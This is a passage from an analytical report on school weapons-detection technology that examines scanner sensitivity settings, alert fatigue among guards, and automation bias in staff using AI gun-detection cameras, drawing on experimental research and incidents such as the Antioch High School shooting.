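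Evolv (2024) said that it disagreed with the allegations and had settled so that it could focus on its work. It stressed that it would pay no money and that the FTC "did not challenge the fundamental effectiveness of our technology". It told NBC Chicago that the inquiry was about its past marketing and that it had always encouraged customers to test the scanners themselves. This was a marketing case, but the complaint, as Ferguson summarized it, alleged that the scanners did not reliably detect guns and knives at average settings, and that allegation is hard to separate from the question of whether the scanners work.

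### What the sensitivity setting changes

Raising the scanner's sensitivity gives guards more chances to find a weapon, but also far more bags to search. At the school of 519 students, flagging 50% of students instead of 25% would raise alerts from 130 to about 259. At 20 seconds each, searches would take 86 staff-minutes a morning instead of 43. To complete the searches during a half-hour arrival period at the higher rate, the school would need three guards only to search, or nine if each search took 60 seconds.

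If the school raises the setting without adding staff, it may catch no more weapons than before. Let *d* be the share of weapons that the scanner flags, and *s* the share of flagged weapons that guards then find. Together they catch

$$d \times s$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the scanner flags 60% of weapons and guards find 95% of those, so they catch 57% of all weapons. A higher sensitivity setting flags 80%, but guards then rush through twice as many bags and find only 70% of the flagged weapons, so they catch 56%. In this example, the higher setting helps only if guards still find more than about 71% of the weapons it flags. Nobody has published the share of flagged weapons that guards find in a school, so districts that change the setting are guessing at that number.

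Evolv introduced a more sensitive setting in 2023 to detect more knives. According to the FTC, the company said the setting would still miss some knives, cause more false alarms and might require more staff. Evolv also advised schools to add conveyor belts and divert harmless items by hand. The FTC argued that this made the scanners more like the cheaper metal detectors they were supposed to improve on.

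Kalamazoo made the same change after its missed gun. The superintendent, Darrin Slade, said the district would turn all its detectors "up to a higher level", according to FOX 17's *Parents Question Security After Loaded Gun Found at Kalamazoo Central*. Officials did not yet know why the system had missed the gun, and said the cause could be the setting or the gun's material. If it was the material, the new setting might lead to more searches without catching the next gun.

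Trump reports that the detectors had been on a "standard" setting and asks who decided that this was good enough. He thinks school officials, not the manufacturer, should make that decision and document it. Whoever decides should also know how many guards will be at the door, since those guards have to search everyone the detectors flag at the new setting.

Kalamazoo is also considering X-ray machines and clear backpacks, according to FOX 17's *KPS weighs new security measures after gun brought into Kalamazoo Central*. Clear backpacks would let a guard see many of the harmless objects without unpacking them. This could shorten the searches that the higher setting creates, but the guard would still need to check the rest of the bag after spotting a laptop.

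## Alert fatigue

Alert fatigue is a decline in how people respond to alerts after many have proved false or unimportant. At the Baltimore City rate of 156 alerts a morning, two guards would each search about 78 students before classes start and find only laptops, cans or bottles on nearly all of them. After a few months of this, a guard may start searches later, do them less carefully or skip some. Verifiers and principals can develop alert fatigue too.

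Alert fatigue can have three causes: tiredness from workload, distrust learned from false alerts, and a reasonable decision to spend less effort on alerts that are rarely real. A school needs to know which cause it is dealing with, because a rest break helps a tired guard but won't restore trust in the scanner.

Most of the evidence comes from laboratory experiments with students. Other evidence comes from a simulated task with airport screeners and a study of air traffic controllers' responses to real alerts. The evidence from schools is a handful of accounts without measurements.

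### How each cause would show

The table gives the pattern one would expect from each cause. These are predictions, which a school could compare with its own records.

| Cause | Response times | Search quality | Missed weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiredness from workload | Lengthen during a busy morning and recover after a rest | Worsens for every bag, even a suspicious one | Rise towards the end of the rush |
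| Learned disbelief | Slow from the first alert of the day | Guards stop at the first familiar object or wave students through | Cluster in alerts that look like earlier false ones |
| Reasonable lowering of effort | Short for routine alerts, longer for unusual ones | Brief for routine bags, thorough when something looks wrong | Rise slightly, mainly for well-hidden weapons |

A change of equipment would help separate the causes. Suppose a district buys a scanner whose alerts are much more often real, and tells the guards so. Guards who had sensibly cut their effort would immediately search more thoroughly. Guards who had learned to disbelieve alerts would probably not change until they had seen several real ones. Tired guards would improve only if the new scanner also gave them fewer bags to search.

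Putting less effort into searches can be reasonable when weapons are rare, because long searches then take many hours of staff time for each extra weapon found. In Baltimore City's pilot, about one alert in 1,750 led to a weapon. Suppose that a 20-second search finds 80% of weapons and a 60-second search finds 95% (both percentages are invented). The longer search would find one extra weapon in roughly 11,700 alerts, at 40 more seconds per alert, or about 130 hours of staff time. Many schools would spend 130 hours to find a gun, but perhaps not to find a small pocketknife.

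The guard and the school may also disagree about how much searching is reasonable. The guard has to face the students who are late for class, while everyone in the building benefits from a thorough search. So even a guard who isn't tired or cynical will search less than the school would want if they consider only the disruption at the door.

### Responding about as often as alarms are true

Psychologists use the term "cry-wolf effect" for what happens when false alarms teach people to disbelieve later alarms. *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) cites Breznitz's 1984 work on false alarms as a source for the effect. Later experiments measured how much less people respond as false alarms become more common.

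Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behavior In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted them with alarms. Depending on the condition, 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were true. About 90% of the students responded to roughly the share of alarms they expected to be true, which is called probability matching. The other 10% responded to nearly all the alarms or nearly none. Bliss's dissertation on the experiment, *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon* (1993), reports that the urgency of the alarm and the difficulty of the main task also changed response rates, but only modestly.

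Probability matching would be dangerous at a school entrance. Suppose a scanner flags 400 students, 100 of whom have weapons, and the guard can't tell which alerts are real. A guard who matches the search rate to the share of real alerts would search 100 of the 400 students and, on average, find 25 of the 100 who have weapons.

| Share of alerts that are real | Alerts | Students searched | Weapons found | Weapons missed |
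|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 133 | 100 | 75 | 25 |
| 50% | 200 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| 25% | 400 | 100 | 25 | 75 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 100 | 1 | 99 |

The guard does 100 searches in every row, because the share searched falls exactly as fast as the number of alerts rises. In general, a guard who matches misses a share of the flagged weapons equal to

$$1 - v$$

where *v* is the share of alerts that are real. At the rate in Baltimore City's pilot, 100 weapons would come with 175,000 alerts, and the guard's 100 searches would most likely find nothing.

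School guards are unlikely to ignore 99.9% of alerts, because the school tells them to search everyone the scanner flags and other people can see whether they do. Matching could still occur less visibly. A guard might open every bag but search only a few properly, and the table would then apply to weapons that only a proper search can find.

Matching is a poor strategy even for someone who only wants to be right as often as possible. When a quarter of alarms are true, a person who ignores them all is right 75% of the time, while a person who responds to a random quarter is right only 62.5% of the time. As Manzey and colleagues point out, ignoring every alarm is the rational choice if most are false, there is no way to check them, and a miss does about as much harm as a false response. In a school, a miss does far more harm than a false response, so guards should respond even when a weapon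 is very unlikely.

An average response rate can also look like matching when hardly anyone is matching. In their first experiment, Manzey and colleagues had 56 students run a simulated chemical plant, with alarms that were true between 10% and 90% of the time. When 10% were true, the students responded to about 16% of alarms in the later part of the session. But among the 35 students whose alarms were true half the time or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of them, 16 responded to only some, and three responded to nearly all. So if a school's guards search 60% of flagged bags properly, every guard may be searching some bags carelessly, or two guards in five may have stopped searching properly altogether. These problems need very different remedies, and a school could tell which it has only by looking at each guard separately.

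### False alarms slow people down

People may also respond to alarms more slowly, even if they don't ignore them. Manzey and colleagues describe an experiment by Getty and others (1995) in which people usually responded quickly when at least 39% of alarms were true, but usually slowly when only 25% were.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, compared the effects of false alarms and misses. They had 32 students keep a drifting target in place with a joystick while watching a deliberately hard-to-read gauge for faults. One group had no alarm and another had a perfect one. A third group's alarm signalled all 40 faults but also sounded in 32 of the 40 trials without a fault. The last group's alarm never sounded falsely but missed 32 of the 40 faults.

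The students who had experienced false alarms took an average of 1.69 seconds to respond to a true alarm, compared with 0.41 seconds for those with the perfect alarm. Students with no alarm took 0.91 seconds to notice the same faults. The students with false alarms still responded to 93% of the true ones, so they hadn't lost all trust in the alarm. They were probably checking the gauge before they responded, which would have been sensible if they hadn't also become worse at telling faults from normal readings than the students with no alarm.

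False alarms reduced reliance as well as compliance, whereas misses reduced only reliance. Even while the alarm was silent, students who had experienced false alarms did worse at the joystick task than those with the perfect alarm, apparently because they kept looking at the gauge. A guard who distrusts a scanner might likewise watch students it hasn't flagged more closely. This could catch a weapon the scanner missed, but it would leave less attention for the bag on the table.

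The effect on reliance is less certain than the effect on response times. Dixon and colleagues had only about eight students in each group. Manzey and colleagues found no such effect in four experiments with 256 people, though they had not designed the experiments specifically to look for it.

All these alarms were right much more often than a school's are. In the experiment by Dixon and colleagues, the alarm prone to false alarms was right 56% of the time. A guard's responses may not keep getting worse in proportion as the share of real alerts falls from 56% to 0.06%, because habit, instructions and the presence of colleagues might maintain a minimum level of effort.

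### A chance to check, and time to do it

The cry-wolf effect nearly disappeared when people could check whether an alarm was true. In Manzey and colleagues' second experiment, 80 students did the same tasks as before but could now open a display that always gave the right answer. Checking took about eight seconds, during which they couldn't earn points on the other task. Even when 90% of alarms were false, the students checked almost all of them and made the right decision on 98%. Nobody ignored more than 90% of the alarms.

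Lengthening the check to about 14 seconds in the third experiment changed little, and only three of 60 students ignored more than 80% of their alarms. In the fourth, the check was short again, but the students had an additional task. They ignored most alarms when 90% were false, and three of the 12 students in that condition ignored more than 90% of them. When 70% were false, checking was still the most common response.

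These results suggest that false alarms do the most harm when people are also too busy to check them. A scanner guard can check an alert by opening the bag, but when 78 students are waiting, the guard is in much the same position as the student participants in the fourth experiment. A district that can't reduce its false alerts may therefore be able to keep its searches careful by adding a guard or spreading out arrival times.

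A bag search is a less reliable way to check an alarm than the experiment's display, which was never wrong. Checking also slowed other work. When half the alarms or fewer were true, students who could check them completed about 19% fewer orders on their other task than students who couldn't. At a school entrance, a similar slowdown would lengthen the line.

The reason for a false alarm also matters. Lees and Lee (2007), in *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response*, put 64 people in a driving simulator with different collision warnings. In two groups, only five of 17 warnings came with a hazard that required action. The other 12 came when something understandable happened, such as a parked car moving slightly, in one group and at apparently random moments in the other.

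Drivers braked for 82% of the understandable false warnings but only 35% of the random ones. This gap overstates how much the kind of warning affected drivers' belief, because a driver who sees a car moving has a reason to brake even without a warning. Their later behaviour is better evidence. At most of the real hazards, drivers who had received understandable false warnings braked more often than those whose warnings had all been accurate. Drivers who had received random warnings slowed down less and swerved more. They also rated their trust in the system 2.5 out of 5, compared with 3.8 for the group with understandable warnings. The kind of warning made no clear difference at a final hazard that developed very suddenly.

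A school could apply this by making sure guards find out what set off the scanner. If a student takes out a metal bottle and then walks through without an alert, the guard learns that the bottle caused the first one. If the guard sends the student on without finding a cause, the alert will seem random.

But an understandable cause can also mislead a guard. The drivers could see the parked car and judge whether it would pull out. A guard can't see inside a closed backpack, and after a hundred alerts caused by binders may assume, before looking, that this one is another binder. Scanning the backpack again without the binder would test that assumption.

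### Air traffic controllers who kept responding

The best evidence against a general cry-wolf effect comes from air traffic controllers doing their real jobs. In *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) used aircraft track records to determine which of 495 alerts about possible midair conflicts were true and whether the controllers had changed an aircraft's course.

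False alerts made up 45% of the total, with a range of 28% to 58%. Controllers at the centres with more false alerts left more alerts without a response, but there was no evidence that they ignored true alerts or responded to them more slowly. Many had dealt with the conflict before the alert came. A conference paper on the same research, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009), covers five facilities and gives slightly different figures (497 alerts, 47% of them false), but reaches the same conclusion.

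Given this finding, not every ignored alert should be counted as fatigue. A controller who can already see that two aircraft will pass safely does good work by ignoring the alert. A school verifier who takes two seconds to cancel an alert for an obvious umbrella may be doing equally good work, and a district would be wrong to treat the short time as a sign of carelessness.

The controllers were probably less prone to alert fatigue than school guards would be. They follow the aircraft on radar before any alert, so they have their own evidence, while a guard usually knows nothing about a student's bag until the scanner flags it. Even at the centre with the most false alerts, about 42% were true, so the study can't show how controllers would respond if fewer than one alert in a thousand were true. With only five facilities to compare, it could also have missed a modest effect.

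However, when a conflict was difficult to picture, controllers relied more on the alerting system to warn them but complied less with its alerts. This suggests that people need alerts most when they find it hardest to judge whether an alert is right.

Other air traffic systems have produced far more false alerts. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* reports that 313 of 315 conflict alerts from a West African system over 11 months were false (99.4%, although the abstract gives 99.9%). The study also surveyed 26 controllers about how the false alerts affected their thinking and behaviour. The share of false alerts is much closer to a school's, but a survey records what controllers say about their responses, and they may not notice that they have become slower.

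Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of conflict alerts for aircraft en route were nuisances. They based the estimate partly on how often and when controllers responded. The method is reasonable if controllers nearly always respond to true alerts, but it can't test whether they do, because a true alert that a controller ignored might be counted as a nuisance. A school would make the same mistake if it recorded every alert its staff dismissed as a false alarm, without checking whether the alert was true.

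False alarms seem to have affected hospital staff differently from controllers. Wickens and colleagues note that earlier research in health care had linked higher false-alarm rates to cry-wolf behaviour, and they had expected to find the same among controllers.

### Airport screeners who dismissed real alarms

Airport screeners are more comparable to school security staff than controllers are, because screeners also look for weapons that hardly anyone carries. In *Automation reliability, human-machine system performance, and operator compliance*, Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger (2020) gave 122 working screeners a simulated X-ray task. The software drew red frames around possible explosives, and the screeners decided whether each bag contained a threat.

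The researchers tried three versions of the software. The first detected 86% of explosives and raised false alarms on 20% of harmless bags, so about 30% of its alarms were true. The second detected 60% of explosives and raised false alarms on 5% of harmless bags, so about half its alarms were true. The third had the same false alarm rate as the second but detected only 21% of explosives, so about 30% of its alarms were true.

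With the version that detected 86%, screeners let through about half of the bare explosives (those without a detonator, wires or a power source) that the software had correctly marked in red. The researchers call this a strong cry-wolf effect, but part of the cause may have been that bare explosives are hard to recognise, since they often look like a harmless lump of organic material on an X-ray. A screener who trusted the software could still look carefully at the marked area and mistake the explosive for food such as cheese.

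The screeners did much better with complete bombs, which they had learned to recognise. With the software's help, they found between 79% and 88% of these, even when the software itself detected few. False alarms therefore seem to do the most harm when a screener can't confirm the threat by looking. In a school, the equivalent would be a gun that fills only a few dozen pixels, or a weapon with an unusual shape inside a full backpack.

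The share of alarms that screeners followed is weak evidence of how well they told true alarms from false ones. According to Huegli's own account in CASRA's security research newsletter, *Science & Security* (2021), screeners complied with 48% of alarms when about half were true, and with 28% or 32% when about 30% were. These figures are consistent with probability matching, but a perfect screener, who accepted every true alarm and rejected every false one, would produce almost the same figures. The screeners did follow true alarms more often than false ones, so they weren't choosing at random, but they also dismissed real explosives.

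Alarms at a real checkpoint are true less often than they were in the test. For 30% of the first version's alarms to be true, about one bag in 11 in the test must have contained explosives. According to CASRA, 1% to 2% of bags at airports do, including those with fake explosives that airports use to test screeners. At that rate, only about 4% to 8% of the same software's alarms would be true. If disbelief grows as true alarms become rarer, the test may have understated the problem. On the other hand, screeners at work know that an explosive could kill people, which may make them less likely to dismiss an alarm.

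Huegli and colleagues recommend giving screeners clear instructions on how to respond when fewer than half of alarms are true. CASRA recommends sending every bag with an alarm to secondary search, so the screener no longer decides whether to believe the alarm. Manzey and colleagues give similar advice for dangerous workplaces where staff can't check an alarm.

Schools with walk-through scanners usually have this rule already, but it works only if staff can keep up. According to CASRA, airports could search 5% of bags without more staff, but searching 20% would be impractical. Baltimore City's scanners flag an even larger share of students, and guards who have to break the rule every morning will start to treat it as optional. The rule also doesn't cover how thorough each search should be, so a school would need to specify that too.

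### What schools report

Nick Caputo, the head of safety and security for Lynchburg City Schools in Virginia, calls alert fatigue "normalcy bias" in MidChes' *Helping Staff and Students Feel Safe Every Day* (2025). He says that a screener who hears repeated alarms starts to think, "Oh, it's just another three ring binder". He worries that someone could exploit this by hiding a weapon among items screeners have learned to ignore.

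Caputo also says that coaches, teachers or administrators often staff the detectors, and that screening is "not their primary duty". A teacher at the door may have a class to prepare, and in Manzey and colleagues' experiment the cry-wolf effect returned when participants were busy with something else. But teachers may work at the door too rarely to tire of alarms, so it isn't obvious that they would do worse than full-time guards.

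His account is believable, but it contains no measurements, such as how often screeners waved students through or whether their searches got shorter during the year. It also appears on the blog of a company that offers security surveys to schools, in an article promoting Bosch's gun detection cameras. Caputo recommends the cameras partly because they can set off a response without a person confirming the detection. They would not solve the problem with the binder, since they can't detect a gun inside a backpack. And if staff no longer check the alerts, every false one could lead to a lockdown.

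In Lynchburg's tests, the cameras did not flag a police officer's holstered gun, and Caputo thinks this prevents another source of normalcy bias. If the system raised an alert each time a school resource officer walked down a hallway, staff would soon expect every alert to show the officer's gun.

TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026) reports that Hempfield Area High School turned off Wi-AI, a system that looks for concealed weapons by measuring how people and objects disturb Wi-Fi signals. Wi-AI sends staff the same kind of alert as camera software and walk-through scanners, by text, email or on a dashboard. During the pilot, it repeatedly mistook binders, metal water bottles and battery packs for weapons.

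The superintendent, Mark Holtzman, said the school had hoped for 95% accuracy and that the system was "not near" it. Even 95% accuracy might have produced too many false alerts. If it meant wrongly flagging 5% of harmless students, a school of 1,000 would have about 50 false alerts every morning. If one entry in 10,000 involved a weapon, staff would handle about 500 false alerts for each weapon brought in.

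CurvePoint, which makes Wi-AI, blamed "environmental challenges" and said that Hempfield was a test site rather than an operational deployment. The district will get its money back, and Holtzman is open to testing the technology again. The school still uses its OPENGATE walk-through detectors.

Hempfield can't be classed as a case of alert fatigue because TechSpot doesn't report how staff responded to the alerts. They may have investigated every one until the school turned the system off. The case does show that a district may reject a detector with too many false alerts, which is better than keeping it and letting staff ignore it.

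Neither Lynchburg nor Hempfield reports a measured decline in how quickly or carefully staff respond to alerts, and neither do the accounts of incidents at other schools described earlier. Guards at the Pittsburgh school that failed to confiscate a weapon after a scanner flagged it may have stopped believing the alerts, but a new guard, a confusing screen or a student who walked away could equally explain the failure.

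The Kenwood case even suggests the opposite. The principal took the alert seriously enough to contact an officer, although more than 99% of Baltimore County's camera alerts had needed no call to the police. Camera alerts are infrequent at any one school, so she may have seen too few to start distrusting them. The district's reviewers see alerts from all 165 schools, so if the cry-wolf effect has developed anywhere in the county, it is more likely to be among them than among principals.

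## Over-reliance on the system

School staff can trust a detection system too much in two ways. They may act on an alert even though the picture in front of them shows something harmless, or they may assume that nobody has a weapon because there was no alert. Both are forms of automation bias. Psychologists call the resulting mistakes commission errors and omission errors, respectively.

The experiments described here mostly tested university students on a simulated flight task, and one tested professional pilots. The evidence from schools consists of incidents, a lawsuit and expert opinion.

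### Why staff can doubt a scanner and believe a camera

Over-reliance on alerts and disbelief in them can occur in the same school. A guard who opens dozens of bags every morning soon learns what usually sets off the scanner. A principal in Baltimore County gets far fewer alerts, and someone in the district office decides what each one was. The principal may get a notice that the office cancelled an alert but not learn why.

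The guard can also look in the bag to settle any doubt, while the principal has only a picture. If the vendor's staff have approved the alert, the principal has another reason to believe it. The same person could therefore wave a flagged backpack through and, later that day, call the police about a camera alert.

Guards who distrust a scanner's alerts may still trust it when it doesn't alert. At a school of 519 students where the scanner flags 30%, about 363 walk through each morning without an alert, and nothing bad happens. Nearly all of those mornings would have been just as safe without a scanner, but the guard has no way to notice that.

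### What people do with an imperfect aid

In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) compared people who did a simulated flight task with a computer that monitored the system and recommended actions to people who did it without one. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes an 80-student experiment with this design in more detail. The students used a joystick to follow a moving target, pressed a button when they passed points on a map, and watched gauges for readings in the red zone. Half of them had a computer that announced these events and told them what to do.

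The computer failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The researchers had told the students that the computer could make both kinds of mistake, and that the gauges and map were always right.

| What the computer did | Events | Average correct with the computer | Average correct without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the right instruction | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
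| Gave no warning | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 2.1 | about 6 |
| Total | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

(The "about 6" follows from the other figures in its column.)

Students who used the computer missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. Those with the computer also followed 65% of its wrong instructions. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six, and only one student followed none.

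Even so, the students with the computer did better over the whole session, because it was usually right. Similarly, a school might find more weapons after it buys a detection system, while its staff become worse at noticing the ones the system misses.

The students knew that the computer was fallible but still made mistakes by relying on it. On average, they underestimated its reliability, thinking that it announced about 81% of events when it actually announced 94%. A guard who knows that a scanner is imperfect may do the same. Students who felt that the computer let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds, but they answered that question after the task and may have been explaining their mistakes.

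School staff have a better excuse for following a system than these students, who could check every instruction against a gauge that was never wrong. A principal looking at a blurred picture has no such reliable check, and a guard can't see inside a backpack the system hasn't flagged.

### Failing to check, or checking and dismissing

The students who followed wrong instructions might have ignored the gauges, or they might have looked at them and believed the computer anyway. To find out which, Skitka gave 70 other students a written story in which they were flying a plane. The computer reported a fire in one engine, while the gauges showed that the other engine was failing. The students learned how often each source was right and then chose which engine to turn off.

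The students in the story generally followed the more reliable source, and when the two were equally reliable, they showed no clear preference for the computer. Skitka concluded that people in the flight task had mostly failed to check the gauges. If the same is true in schools, telling a verifier to be sceptical will help less than putting the second camera view on the screen next to the first. But the students had plenty of time and no real plane to fly, so they may have been more rational than they would be at work.

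A further experiment found a different bias, towards taking action. In a story about a nuclear power plant, 61 students had to decide whether to shut down a reactor. For half of them, the computer recommended a shutdown and the gauges showed nothing wrong. For the other half, the gauges showed a problem and the computer did not recommend a shutdown. On a scale from −1 (always follow the gauges) to +1 (always follow the computer), the first group averaged 0.36 and the second −0.38. Both groups therefore leaned towards a shutdown by almost the same amount, and they leaned further when an overheating reactor could release radioactivity.

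This matters for schools because a weapons alert nearly always calls for action, and doing nothing could have terrible consequences. Someone who calls the police about a doubtful picture may be showing the same preference for action as the students, and might have called just as quickly if a parent had reported the object.

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, explain both kinds of error largely through attention. In their account, people become complacent about an automated system when they have several things to do and their manual tasks compete with it for attention, so they check it less and miss its failures. Automation bias depends on similar processes, since a person who is short of attention can use the system's advice instead of looking for other evidence. By this reasoning, a teacher who runs the scanner while breaking up an argument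 in the line is more likely to assume that no alert means no weapon than one who has nothing else to do, even if both have the same opinion of the scanner.

### Experts, training and a second pair of eyes

Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in experts as well as novices, and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it. They also concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, which affects teams as well as individuals.

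Training that cannot prevent over-reliance may still reduce it. In a second flight experiment, Skitka tested 48 students working alone and 48 pairs. One group was told that they could check the computer's instructions, and a second that they must. A third group was also told about automation bias and the errors it causes. On average, the first group followed 3.84 of six wrong instructions, the second 3.31 and the third 2.59.

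The briefing on automation bias cut commission errors (following a wrong instruction from the system) by about a third compared with the ordinary instructions, but it did not reduce omission errors (missing an event the system failed to flag). That makes sense if attention is the cause, because a wrong instruction gives people a chance to remember the warning, while a missed event gives them nothing to react to. A school that briefs its verifiers on automation bias might get fewer needless escalations, but its guards probably wouldn't catch more of the weapons that a scanner misses.

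The word "Verify" next to each instruction made no difference. A second person made no difference either, as Skitka, Mosier and Burdick also report in their journal article on the experiment. The second person helped monitor the screen but also had multiplication problems to do, so the result may not apply to a colleague with no other work. It is still a reason for caution in a school that counts a busy secretary as its second check.

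Holding people accountable for their decisions is another possible remedy. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested this on pilots who flew simulated flights in computerised cockpits. Telling pilots that they would be held accountable had no significant effect on their performance, but pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. Careful pilots may simply be more likely to feel accountable, so this doesn't show that a district could reduce errors by making its staff feel more accountable. A single experiment also can't rule out an effect of imposed accountability.

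A verifier's work is more like reading medical images than flying a simulator. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) found that wrong AI suggestions made radiologists significantly less accurate at reading mammograms, whatever their level of experience. Radiologists know far more about mammograms than a school verifier is likely to know about guns in blurred pictures, so even verifiers with military or police experience could still be misled by a wrong alert.

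A confidence score is more likely to help a verifier decide when to doubt the software if it measures how often the software is right. The students in the story about the plane made good use of reliability figures, which showed how often each source was right. The 90% reported for the Kenwood alert probably did not measure this. A verifier who treats such a score as the chance of a gun would be more biased with it than without it. The share of earlier alerts from the same camera that turned out to be guns would be more useful, though it would be close to zero at most schools.

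An explanation such as a box around the object is similarly limited, because it shows which part of the picture caused the alert but doesn't give the verifier another picture of the object. It also doesn't ensure that people trust the system the right amount. In Huegli's study, airport screeners dismissed many explosives that the software had correctly marked.

### Telling bias from deliberate caution

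Responding to a false alert doesn't by itself show that staff or police trusted the system too much, though critics often conclude that it does. Suppose one alert in 200 shows a gun, and a particular picture is ten times as likely to come from a gun as from a harmless object. The chance of a gun is then about 5%. One reviewer correctly estimates 5%, while another trusts the alert too much and estimates 50%. If the school considers a miss 99 times as bad as a false escalation, anyone who thinks the chance is above 1% should call the police, so both reviewers call and the school locks down either way.

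A record of each reviewer's confidence at the time would distinguish a cautious reviewer from a biased one. A log of what the reviewer opened would also help, since a cautious person who has time will usually look for more evidence, while a biased one may stop at the first picture. Their messages to the police would differ too. The cautious reviewer would say that the object is probably harmless but needs checking, and the biased one would report a gun.

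A district could also show reviewers the same pictures with and without the software's mark. The mark should somewhat raise their estimates of the chance of a weapon, because an alert is real evidence. The increase is a bias only if it is larger than the software's record justifies. To test for a general preference for action, the district could present some of the pictures as tips from a parent. If reviewers escalate those as often as the software's alerts, their decisions don't depend on the warning coming from a computer.

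Public records contain very little of this evidence. The published accounts of the clarinet lockdown omit how sure ZeroEyes' reviewers were. The Kenwood records are better because they include times and some messages. If the principal did write that the object "might not" be a weapon, she was probably being cautious. Interviews after the event are a poor substitute for a log. Mosier and colleagues reported that pilots in the accountability experiment sometimes "remembered" expected cues that had not been there, and a school reviewer could just as honestly remember a trigger that wasn't there.

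The term "over-reliance" can lead people to choose the wrong remedy. Alberdi et al. (2009) argue that it suggests a mistaken idea of why errors happen, and that the usual responses, training and new procedures, don't address every cause. At Kenwood, for example, the principal apparently overlooked a cancellation, and training her to distrust AI would not have made the cancellation easier to see.

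"Over-reliance" is also a poor description when the scanner gives no alert and staff have no other information. A guard who lets an unflagged student walk into school is following the procedure. If the student has a knife that the scanner can't reliably detect, as in Utica, the mistake was made by whoever decided that unflagged students need no other check, or by whoever led that person to think so.

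### Antioch High School

In January 2025, a student opened fire in the Antioch High School cafeteria and killed a classmate. The school's camera software sent no alert about his gun. The district says he was too far from the cameras. In a statement printed in full in WPLN News' *He survived the Antioch High shooting*, the software vendor, Omnilert, says its software ran on only about a quarter of the school's cameras, including one in the cafeteria that pointed at a different part of the room. The company says the district or the school chose the cameras. It also says the software was working, because the same camera later triggered alerts for police officers' guns.

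On the district's account, a camera may have had the gun in view but too far away for the software to recognise, while on Omnilert's, no camera with the software could see the gun. The cafeteria footage should settle the question, and a lawsuit may make it public. Antonyous Henin, a student who was shot in the arm, sued Omnilert on May 1, 2026, in Davidson County Circuit Court, according to Bearing Arms' *Student Injured in Antioch Shooting Sues AI Detection Company* (2026). SecurityInfoWatch's *Legal Brief* calls the case one of the first major legal challenges to AI gun detection in American schools. Henin's lawyer told WPLN News that the company changed its marketing after the shooting. Omnilert had not yet answered the suit in court when WPLN reported on it.

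On either account, the lack of an alert that morning was almost no evidence that the school was free of guns. The odds formula for alerts has a counterpart for silence:

$$\text{odds of a weapon after silence} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-d}{1-f}$$

Suppose that one in five students who bring a gun shows it openly before using it, that a quarter of the cameras run the software, and that the software recognises 90% of the guns those cameras see. The share of guns the system detects, *d*, is then 0.2 × 0.25 × 0.9, or 4.5%. If the false-alert rate, *f*, is low, a day without an alert lowers the odds that a student brought a gun by less than 5%. A scanner that detects 90% of guns and flags 10% of harmless students would lower the odds for an unflagged student by about 89%. All these figures are invented, but the size of the difference comes mainly from concealment, because cameras cannot see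 hidden guns.

Staff won't learn from experience whether a silent system can detect a gun. If someone brings a gun to a school on one day in 1,000, a camera system that is switched off will be silent every day, and on 999 of those 1,000 days there will be no gun to detect. Staff could watch it for years and conclude that its silence is reliable.

Omnilert told Undark that it now recommends running the software on all eligible cameras where feasible. In the example, this raises *d* to 18%, which is a real gain but leaves more than four in five guns undetected. Detection might also have come too late at Antioch. Omnilert believes that the gun stayed hidden until the student was in the cafeteria, and he fired all ten shots within 17 seconds. Musa reports in *This AI technology was supposed to detect guns in school* that the company's chief executive told CNN the system starts an emergency response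 in under 20 seconds in most cases. A perfectly placed camera might therefore have brought help sooner but not prevented any of the shots.

A district spokesman, Sean Braisted, told CNN that the software would have worked in an attack like the one at Nashville's Covenant School in 2023, where the attacker came from outside. This is plausible, since the cameras can detect a gun carried openly along a hallway. But success in that kind of attack would be little evidence that the system could detect a pistol hidden under a student's jacket.

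None of these accounts shows that Antioch's staff became less vigilant because of the software. Showing that would require evidence of what staff believed the cameras covered and whether the school cut back supervision after the software went live in February 2024. There is more reason to suspect over-reliance by the district, which had spent about $1 million on the software while the school had no metal detectors. That isn't proof, because districts also avoid metal detectors for other reasons, including cost and the effect on students. Since the shooting, Nashville has put Omnilert on more cameras and added Evolv scanners in all its middle and high schools.

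### Whether the systems draw attention away from students

Some critics think detection systems make schools less safe by changing how people behave. David Riedman told IPVM that entrance detectors can create "a false sense of security" that no weapon is inside. Undark cites Hannah Quay-de la Vallee of the Center for Democracy and Technology on the danger of over-reliance. She says schools lose resources they could have spent on something more effective. Neither critic gives data on whether staff watch students less after a school installs a system.

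Vendors reply that staff weren't watching the cameras before the software was installed. In its statement on Antioch, Omnilert says that most schools use their cameras only to review emergencies afterwards. *AI Supports Human Operators*, an article in the trade magazine Security Today, adds that schools can't afford armed guards at every entrance, and that software lets existing staff cover the whole campus. The article concedes that too many false alarms can overwhelm teams that monitor dozens of locations.

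The vendors are probably right about the video. If nobody watches a camera, software that finds even a few guns on it is an improvement. Riedman is worried about people in hallways and at doors, and for them the answer depends on how much less they notice. Let *u* be the share of guns that staff would notice without any system, and *a* the share of the remaining guns that they notice when the system is silent. The school finds more guns with the system if

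$$d + (1-d)\,a > u$$

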